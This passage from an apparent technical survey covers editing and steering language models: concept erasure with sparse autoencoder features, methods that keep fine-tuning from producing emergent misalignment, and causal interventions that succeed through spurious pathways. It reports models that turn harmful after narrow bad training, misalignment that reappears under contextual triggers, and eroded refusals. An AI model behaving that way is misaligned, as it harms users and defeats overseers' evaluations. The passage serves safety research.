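The strongest reply, given the addition example, is that truthfulness is an easy target. A single push in one direction is enough, whereas an interchange of the carry has to change the answer to 81 with one source and leave it at 91 with another. The experiment therefore weakens evidence from steering more than evidence from interchanges with varied sources. Facts are more specific than truthfulness, but an edit that always produces "Paris" is also a fixed push, and Hase and colleagues found that it works at almost any location. In both cases, the remedy is to give other locations the same amount of optimisation before crediting the chosen one.

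### Removing a concept

Replacing a weight matrix W with W − ddᵀW, where d is a direction of length one, stops the matrix from writing anything along d. But one direction rarely captures a body of knowledge such as the Harry Potter books, so researchers have turned to the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models by changing activations rather than weights. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective, so they set them to negative values. Doing this to individual features could remove the answers to some questions with little damage outside biology. Using several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, an existing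 method that fine-tunes the model's internal representations.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, moved the operation into the weights. Their method, PISCES, uses the fact that a feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the rows of its second matrix:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The input determines the weights a, while the vectors v are parameters that an editor can change. An SAE trained on the outputs can also decompose these vectors. The researcher first selects features whose decoder directions promote or suppress tokens related to the concept, and checks them by hand. For each feature, PISCES then finds the maximum value across the vectors and edits every vector in which the feature's value is at least τ times that maximum. It replaces the value with −μ times the maximum, rebuilds the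 vector and puts it back into the model.

Suppose a Harry Potter feature has values of 10, 4 and 1 in three vectors, with τ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5. The edit sets the feature to −5 in the first two vectors and leaves the third unchanged. Leaving weakly related vectors alone matters because the SAE rebuilds each vector imperfectly, and the errors add up.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models and compared PISCES with RMU, ELM (which trains a low-rank adapter), and the direct editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They tried 100 settings for each method. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy on the erased concept after they fine-tuned the edited model on texts about that concept, excluding any that contained answers to the test questions.

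| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
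| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU were practically equal until retraining, after which RMU had lost almost all of its effect. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it had also destroyed much of the model's other knowledge. PISCES is the only method in the comparison that combined precision with some resistance to retraining. Even so, "erasure" is too strong a word for what it does. The retraining texts lacked the answers, so a rise from 7.7 to 65.4 per cent suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

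The result also depends on which features the SAE learned. PISCES worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and badly for uranium, which did not. Erasing concepts that required more features tended to remove more general knowledge too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only feed-forward blocks, and attention heads may hold some of the knowledge that came back.

### Keeping training away from a concept

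Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than its developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If this wider change depends on an internal variable, blocking that variable during training should prevent the change while still letting the model learn the narrow behavior.

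Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They look for candidate directions with principal components or an SAE, inspect the texts that activate each one, and keep those that express the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the chosen subspace from the activations. For one direction w of length one, this means

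h_new = h − (h·w)w

Projecting out w = (0.6, 0.8) changes the activation (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), which has no component along w. Later layers don't receive that component, so training can't reduce the loss by strengthening it. After training, the developer runs the model without the projection. For models trained on insecure code, Casademunt and colleagues reported that this method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or reducing performance on the coding task.

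Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of a projection. They compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after a misaligning fine-tune and list the SAE features that changed most. They keep a feature only if raising it makes the original model misaligned and lowering it repairs the fine-tuned one (or the reverse, for features that fell). Then they start again from the original model and add a second term to the loss:

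L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, z − z_original)²

The sum covers the selected features that rise with misalignment, and a mirrored term penalizes decreases in those that fall. If a feature in the sum had a value of 2 in the original model, a value of 5 adds a penalty of 9λ and a value of 1 adds none.

They selected 20 features using bad financial advice. Ordinary fine-tuning on that advice made 40 per cent of answers to general questions misaligned. Penalising the features with λ = 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent, and λ = 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. The same features also worked for training on other subjects. Averaged over six domains, an intermediate λ cut misalignment by 93 per cent, raised incoherence by 2.7 points and weakened learning of the intended task by 4.1 per cent. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had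 changed most, had only a partial effect or none. Wang and Veitch ask for this kind of control comparison, and it makes the selected features more credible than a successful edit alone would.

However, misalignment gradually returned after further passes over the data, even with strong penalties. Freezing all layers after the blocked one made no difference, but replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again. A new search at that layer found other features that could now steer the behaviour, and blocking those too kept misalignment lower. Training can therefore produce misalignment through the original 20 features, but also through others when those are blocked. Concept ablation fine-tuning would be vulnerable to the same problem if its subspace left out a direction that training could use. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include it in their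 comparisons, so their results don't show which method works better.

### Preventive steering

Chen and colleagues suggested almost the opposite in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. Their method, preventive steering, adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training examples would push the activations 4 units along the direction for malice. If the steering vector already supplies those 4 units, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies more than 4 units, training moves the weights away from the trait to compensate.

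In an independent test, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of subtly harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. Each percentage comes from a single run.

| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, preventive steering | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, preventive steering |
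|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Preventive steering cut general misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average and made the answers more coherent. Outside the coding task, it also kept the model from learning much of what the examples taught, such as bad legal advice. This shows that the vector does not separate the narrow lesson from the general trait. On harmless tasks the method did no damage, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6 to 48.8 per cent.

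Adding the malice vector during reinforcement learning clearly failed. Without the vector, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about arithmetic problems raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With the vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38 per cent. In reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it writes itself, and the vector presumably makes those answers worse training data.

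Inoculation prompting, the prompt-based counterpart to preventive steering, adds an instruction to misbehave to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that one system prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant substantially reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. Kaczér and colleagues found it weaker than preventive steering in the 7-billion-parameter model, where it removed between a third and a half of the misalignment, but it did no harm in reinforcement learning. Their preferred method uses no internal variable. It mixes in 5 per cent of ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. This cut misalignment by 94.3 per cent and let the model learn the narrow task, although its answers were less coherent than with preventive steering. Ustaomeroglu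 and Qu found that blocking features gave a better balance than preventive steering or inoculation prompting, though they were testing their own method.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited the method on data that directly show sycophancy or hallucination. Fine-tuning on these data raised the traits to between 89 and 100 per cent, and preventive steering only partly reduced them. The table shows the results for hallucination at the highest steering strength and the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test.

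| Model | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests answered, without steering | Harmful requests answered, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The intervention changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to prevent, while general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. This side effect was welcome, and part of it may be the return of refusals that the fine-tuning had eroded. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and mixed. In Llama, successful attacks on HarmBench rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, although a second test showed slightly fewer unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test random vectors, so it is uncertain how much of this depends on the vectors' particular directions. Their weak suppression need not contradict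 the earlier 96.6 per cent, because it is easier to stop a trait from spreading to unrelated questions than to train a model on examples of the trait without the model learning it.

### What to measure after an edit

A lasting change calls for the same isolation tests as a temporary one, and some more besides, because nobody can switch it off when it goes wrong. Paraphrases come first. Hase and colleagues apply the rewrite score to new wordings of the edited statement, some of them preceded by unrelated text. They also check neighbouring subjects, for which the edited answer would be false:

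neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

If editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris raises the probability that it also places another Seattle landmark there from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

None of these scores measures whether the model also updates the facts that follow from the edited one. A model that now places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, far from the Pacific. If it answers "Paris" but still names the United States as the country, the edit has changed its answers to one kind of question and left its knowledge inconsistent.

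Tests of unrelated knowledge should again include subjects close to the target. After ELM erased a concept from Gemma, the model kept 89 per cent of its general knowledge but only 54 per cent of its knowledge of similar subjects. Most of that loss would not have shown up on a broad benchmark alone. After a change to training, tests should also measure refusals in more than one way, because the measures often disagreed in the audit by Tang and colleagues.

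Testing whether a change persists requires further training. For removed knowledge, this means fine-tuning on related texts that don't contain the answers, as in the test of PISCES. For a constraint on training, it means continuing well after the constraint first appears to work, since blocking features would have looked like a complete solution after a single pass over the data. The test questions should also include some that resemble the training examples, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, including inoculation prompting, can leave a model that behaves well on general questions but becomes misaligned when the context contains certain triggers. The paper did not test preventive steering, so whether that method leaves similar triggers is an open question.

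## When an intervention works through the wrong pathway

Interchanges with varied sources are less likely to mislead than an edit that always pushes in one direction, but they can still succeed for the wrong reason. This can happen with only two coordinates.

### How a swap can join two unrelated directions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first is −1 for masculine subjects such as "the man" and +1 for feminine ones such as "the woman", and no later layer uses it to choose a verb. The verb is plural if the second coordinate is above 0 and singular otherwise. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −0.6 for every input.

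A researcher now tests the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The search returns the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and the researcher replaces the masculine base's component along v with the feminine source's component.

- The base (−1, −0.6) has a component of −1.6/√2 along v.
- The source (1, −0.6) has a component of 0.4/√2.
- The difference is 2/√2, or √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1).
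- The new activation is (−1, −0.6) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.4).

The second coordinate is now above 0, so the verb turns plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. But gender never controlled the verb in this model. The two inputs only differed in gender, and the swap moved the verb coordinate by half of that difference.

The reverse swap also works. A masculine source moves the feminine base from (1, −0.6) to (0, −1.6), and the verb stays singular. But copying both coordinates from the feminine source moves the masculine base to (1, −0.6) and leaves the verb unchanged. Copying more of the source removes the effect, which would be odd if the direction held a real variable.

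Ordinary behaviour already refutes this hypothesis, because the model writes "the woman is" without intervention. A swap between two feminine subjects also leaves the verb singular, where the hypothesis predicts a plural. The hypothesis that the model uses a carry in addition is more dangerous. A program with a carry and a good model both answer every ordinary addition problem correctly, so only interventions can show whether the model uses a carry.

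### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this geometry in language models. They call a direction disconnected if it distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on later layers, like the gender coordinate above. A dormant direction could change the output but has the same value for both inputs, like the verb coordinate. Adding the two produces a direction that passes the test:

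v_illusory = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward blocks. A block in GPT-2 has four times as many hidden neurons as outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on the block's output. With so many disconnected directions, one could easily happen to correlate with the variable.

Their main example is a task, later included in *MIB*, that uses sentences like the one about Mary and John. DAS found a direction in one feed-forward block that seemed to encode the position of the names, although an earlier analysis of the same model had found that this block contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that the block really holds the variable in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out. Their argument predicts a similar direction in every feed-forward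 block that lies between two components communicating a variable, and it would be strange if all of these blocks contained such an exact cancellation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* does not reject subspace interventions altogether. It identifies a direction for the same variable in the residual stream, confirms that direction's role with further experiments on the mechanism, and argues that this site is less prone to the illusion. It also shows that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. A dormant pathway could therefore explain why ROME, which makes rank-one changes, can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

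In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the test for an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero and repeats the swap with what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the third unit carries the signal. Swapping along the direction (0, 0, 1) from x = 5 into x = 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output only to 1.8, so the test rejects the one direction that everybody agrees is genuine.

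The test does no better with a spurious direction. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The second unit, which is 0 for every ordinary input, supplies 4 of those 5. By the same calculation as before, the remaining part of this direction raises the output to 2.6, so the spurious direction scores as more genuine than the real one. The result also changes if the researcher rescales the remaining part to length one, which Wu and colleagues say the original code does. Both directions then give the full output of 5 and pass.

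They argue that activations naturally vary along directions the next matrix ignores, so a real variable will usually have a component along them. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the directions in feed-forward blocks was between 0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model completed 91.6 per cent of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap narrowed the gap between the logits of the two names. An intervention that narrows this gap but almost never changes the answer would not have convinced many users of DAS.

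Wu and colleagues are right that a component in an ignored direction is not a sign of illusion, and that the original example was weak by the usual standard. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 is still not a good account of how the network copies numbers. They would say that finding such a pathway reveals a fact about the network's latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the claim is only that the direction can control the output, but misleading if the claim is that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.

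### Curved maps can fit any program

Both examples so far used linear directions. The problem becomes much worse when the search also allows nonlinear maps of the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful alignment maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

In the extreme case, the map works like a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, run the researcher's program on it and write the result into a coordinate labelled "carry". After the swap, the inverse of the map can select an activation from which the network happens to give the program's answer. The network only needs to have some activation that produces each possible answer. Because the program runs inside the map, a perfect IIA is then no evidence that the network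 itself runs the program.

Allowing only linear maps rules out this trick but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or stored nonlinearly. A more flexible search would raise the accuracy, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. It is also unclear whether the gain on city attributes from adding a tanh function to DAS justifies the extra complexity.

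### Departures from natural activations

In the copying network, the hidden state (3, 2, 1) never occurs without an intervention. But in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues show why checking whether an edited activation looks natural is not enough to detect spurious success.

Unnatural activations are almost unavoidable. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same happens for nearly every other shape, given enough pairs of base and source. In language models, Grant and colleagues found measurable departures from natural activations with mean differences, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS.

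Many of these departures are harmless. In the copying network, a swap along the third unit gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state either, but the mismatch between the first and third units has no effect because the first unit's output weight is 0. Other departures are harmful because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the three outputs sum to more than 0. Two inputs belong to class A and two to class B, and a researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages.

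| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, while the second works through a unit that class A normally uses. Moving the first edited activation back to the nearest mixture of natural A activations turns off unit 3, and the edit no longer succeeds.

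A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, C, as does a number set by the context. The edited network produces A when this number is below 0.75, but C when it is between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, no value below 1 would produce C. A researcher who tested only contexts with numbers below 0.75 would see the edit succeed every time.

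As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the values the edit is meant to set. Small penalties reduced the departures of Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering IIA. In small artificial networks, subspaces with smaller departures also worked better on new classes. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart.

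To test whether interventions work through the wrong pathway, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds only when activity along a given direction exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the model's ordinary answers on those prompts stay the same. Liu and Chen could then switch the units off to check whether each successful intervention had depended on them.

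An edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine or spurious. Liu and Chen measured how often a spurious success had a higher distance than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. For two common distance measures, this figure was between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about "he" and "she", and it never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Spurious successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones, possibly because a small change in the activation can change the answer through a planted pathway.

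DAS also found directions that worked through the planted pathways. When the pathways involved neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 46 to 76 per cent in the two largest models. Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough for a small push to change the answer, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary models. They do show that gradient descent is not biased towards the mechanism a model normally uses, which weakens the argument that spurious directions arise only in searches with a very low IIA.

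### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that a model does use. Sutter and colleagues define one kind of direction for the input side of a feature and another for its output side.

A discriminative direction separates activations by a clear margin into two groups, according to a property of the input. A steering direction controls an aspect of the output, so that values above a threshold reliably give one result and values below the opposite threshold give the other. A feature found by an alignment map is a parasite feature if the map uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, but the two directions operate independently in the model.

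Sutter and colleagues admit that "independently" is hard to define in a deep network, but they suggest that either of two conditions should usually be sufficient. The first is that the two properties are unrelated in the training data, like a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that the two directions do not interact inside the model, so moving along one does not change the other's threshold.

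Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case of parasites in which the discriminative direction is disconnected from later layers and the steering direction is dormant. In other parasites, the model may use the discriminative direction for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may be active too. The edited activation can then resemble those that other inputs produce naturally, which makes the parasite harder to detect by looking for unusual activations.

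### When a parasite must exist

By the main theorem, an invertible linear map can always create a parasite under two conditions. There must be a discriminative direction and a steering direction that do not lie on the same line. The activations in each group must also be close together along the discriminative direction, compared with their distance from the steering threshold. Swaps between groups then move the output across the threshold, while swaps within a group do not.

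The two-coordinate model illustrates the last condition. Suppose the gender coordinate ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 for feminine subjects and from −1.1 to −0.9 for masculine ones, and the verb is reliably plural when its coordinate is above 0.1 and singular when it is below −0.1. The verb coordinate starts at −0.6. A swap between genders changes the gender coordinate by at least 1.8 and must make the verb plural, which means raising the verb coordinate by more than 0.7. A swap within a gender changes the gender coordinate by at most 0.2 and must leave the verb singular, which means raising the verb coordinate by less than 0.5. If the map moves the verb coordinate by m for every unit of gender, any m between 0.39 and 2.5 meets both requirements. Because this range is wide, Sutter and colleagues expect many pairs of properties to satisfy the theorem.

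A second theorem covers rotations, the maps that standard DAS uses, but it needs stricter assumptions. A rotation cannot amplify a difference, and in this example its m is at most 0.5. That is enough to move the verb coordinate from −0.6 to above 0.1. If the coordinate were −1.5, no rotation could move it far enough, but a linear map with m = 1 still could. The theorem therefore assumes that the two groups are far apart relative to the natural range of the steering direction, and that the activations in each group vary little in both directions.

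The proofs also assume, without listing it as a condition, that the model already gives the program's answer. They show that a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged, so the output after the swap matches the program's only if it did before. This assumption holds for addition but not for the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

### From gender to verbs, and from the carry to the sum

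The main experiments use maps slightly more general than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two. Sutter and colleagues chose two coordinates partly because a plane is easy to plot.

In the first task, they tried to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, a model that handles both kinds of agreement well. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others, changing the activation at the last token of the subject. For pairs of the same gender, training rewarded leaving the output unchanged. The experiment therefore tests whether a map can connect gender to verbs, not whether the model follows the full false rule.

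The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the target verb over the original one. In Pythia, the richer maps had strong effects across many layers, larger than those of rotations. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best score was 2.83 with a richer map and 2.03 with a rotation, meaning that the swaps multiplied the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, at 2.53 compared with 2.46. Sutter and colleagues do not settle why, but one possibility is that rotations can find parasites in that model.

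Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so the first result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second task tests the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99 per cent of these problems, but rotations had not aligned well with its carry. Sutter and colleagues trained the richer maps on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the prompt and tested them on 1,000 others. These maps controlled the tens digit with high accuracy and worked best at layer 20.

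Further tests were needed to tell whether the success was genuine. Such a result would usually be taken to mean that a slightly better search had found the missing variable. The extra flexibility is modest, and a real carry variable might well need it.

### Sweeping the subspace

The first test maps what the model does at each point of the learned plane. The researcher moves the activations of random prompts to points spread evenly over the plane, records how the output changes, and plots the results together with the natural activations.

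If a variable is real, the natural activations of each group of inputs should lie in the region that produces that group's output. Sutter and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a map for agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs. But for gender and for the carry, the two groups were separated along one diagonal of the plot while the output changed along the other, and the natural activations of both groups lay in the region where the output stayed the same. Moving the activation for an addition problem with a carry to where problems without one lie would therefore not change the sum. The sum changes by 10 only when the swap pushes the activation sideways, away from both groups.

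This is the clearest evidence that the carry result is parasitic, but a sweep has limits. A subspace with 16 dimensions is too large to cover with points or inspect by eye. Many points in the plane are also far from any natural activation, so the output there may reflect a general disturbance to the model. Two diagonals at right angles are only one sign of independence, and a parasite whose two directions lie closer together would produce a less obvious plot.

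### Removing the subspace

If the model reads the carry from the learned plane, removing that plane should make its arithmetic less accurate. The ones digits add up to more than 9 in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so a model that treated every missing carry as 0 would get up to 45 per cent of its sums wrong.

Sutter and colleagues removed the component of each activation that lay in the learned plane, and accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The learned plane may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but the model clearly does not depend on a carry stored there.

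The result does not prove that the model never uses the plane. Later components sometimes compensate when a researcher removes part of a network, so a part can seem unnecessary even if the model normally uses it. The model could also hold a second copy of the carry elsewhere. A large loss would be ambiguous too, because the model may use a parasite's steering direction. Removing that direction could harm the model even though its link to the discriminative direction was spurious. For the gender task there is nothing to measure, since the model does not follow the false rule.

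### Trying nonsense variables

A successful search for a variable is weak evidence that the model uses it if the same search also succeeds with variables that cannot exist. Sutter and colleagues searched for features that still depended on the carry but changed its effect on the answer from 10 to another number. With an effect of 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works this way, yet the maps were at least 96.6 per cent accurate for every number from 1 to 9.

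They also used a review's topic to control the sentiment Llama assigned to it. For sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", they trained a map to associate entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", regardless of the adjectives. Swapping in the topic from a sentence about breakfast then made "negative" more likely. For nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swapping topics multiplied the odds of the target word by 37 on average.

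A good nonsense variable leaves the model's ordinary answers correct, as the altered carry does, so ordinary behaviour cannot rule it out and it is subject to the same test as the serious hypothesis. The search should use the same amount of data and training for both.

If a class of maps also succeeds with a nonsense variable, it is too permissive for its accuracy to count as evidence. Even so, the model may contain the variable the researcher proposed. Llama, for example, may store a carry non-linearly or at another position, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Failure with nonsense variables is reassuring but not conclusive, because the researcher may have picked combinations for which no convenient steering direction exists.

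### Comparing later activity with natural runs

Since distance at the site of the edit is a poor guide, Liu and Chen look at what happens afterwards. They record the range of each later feed-forward neuron in natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run. They then repeat the edited run, forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and calculate

HPC = max(0, lead before − lead after) / typical natural lead

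The lead is the amount by which the chosen answer's logit exceeds the other answer's. The hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is the drop in the lead divided by a typical natural lead. If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and a typical natural lead is 2, the HPC is 1.5. A high HPC means that the answer depended on activity that natural runs do not show.

This test distinguished spurious from genuine successes well when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of their natural ranges, scoring from 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unnatural, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moves the activity towards nearby natural patterns did better on some tasks, but no version was reliable.

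The same test roughly indicates how common the problem is without planted pathways. In each of the four models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions, including DAS, had an HPC above 1. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the strongest direction at the site or the direction ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1.

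These figures are encouraging for ordinary DAS, but the test would have missed most hidden pathways that keep neurons within their ranges. With planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80 to 94 per cent of spurious successes when neurons left their ranges and at most 2.6 per cent when they did not. The test covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can also miss a pathway that runs through attention. It is likely to miss parasite features too, because their steering directions can be naturally active. The test can also wrongly flag an intervention, because forcing neurons into their ranges can itself trigger compensation in later layers. The 49 cases are therefore candidates, not confirmed examples.

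### Restricting the map

The simplest way to make spurious solutions harder to find is to start with rotations and few dimensions, and to run the other checks whenever success requires a more flexible map. In the addition task, a researcher following this approach would have been rightly suspicious of the carry, which appeared only after Sutter and colleagues relaxed the map. But the rotation theorem and the results from GPT-2 Medium show that simple maps can also produce spurious solutions, and a strict limit on flexibility will miss variables whose representations are curved.

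Another option is to restrict the map's effects. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS that keeps later activity close to that seen in natural runs with the target answer. In GPT-2 with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, so the model's own mechanism could produce nearly all the successes once the penalty steered the search towards it.

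The penalty helped only when the search could reach that mechanism. When Liu and Chen excluded the subspace that carried the model's own signal from the search, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining ones still worked through the planted pathways. They have not tested the penalty on a larger model.

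## What a failed intervention says about the abstraction

A null result, meaning little or no effect, counts against an abstraction only after the researcher has ruled out other explanations. Suppose a researcher changes what seems to be the carry in 27 + 64 and the model still answers 91. The model may have no carry variable, but the edit may also have been too weak, or the model may hold a second copy of the carry that the edit didn't change.

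| Possible explanation | Diagnostic experiment | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Show the model the concept without its usual words, and the words without the concept | The direction or feature follows the words |
| Wrong layer or token | Exchange the whole activation at each layer and position | The answer changes at other sites but not at the chosen one |
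| Wrong strength or sign | Try a wide range of strengths in both directions | An effect appears at another setting |
| The direction detects the variable but does not set it | At the same site, try a vector trained on the wanted output | The trained vector works |
| There is a redundant copy | Edit several sites together | Single edits fail and the joint edit works |
| The code is nonlinear | Fit separate directions for different values or kinds of input | Each direction works only near the examples used to make it |
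| The abstraction is false | Test a rival program that predicts different answers | The answers follow the rival program |

It is best to check strength and place first, because a mistake in either can make the other tests fail too.

### Strength, sign and place

A small increase in steering strength can turn no effect into a complete one. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, used a single direction to remove the formatting marks that Gemma 2 2B puts around JSON, a data format. Below a strength of 2.5 every reply kept the marks, and above 3.5 none did. A researcher who stopped at 2 would have reported no effect. The strength needed also varies between models. The same method needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in a small Qwen model and 1 in a small Llama model to change the answers to questions about invented places.

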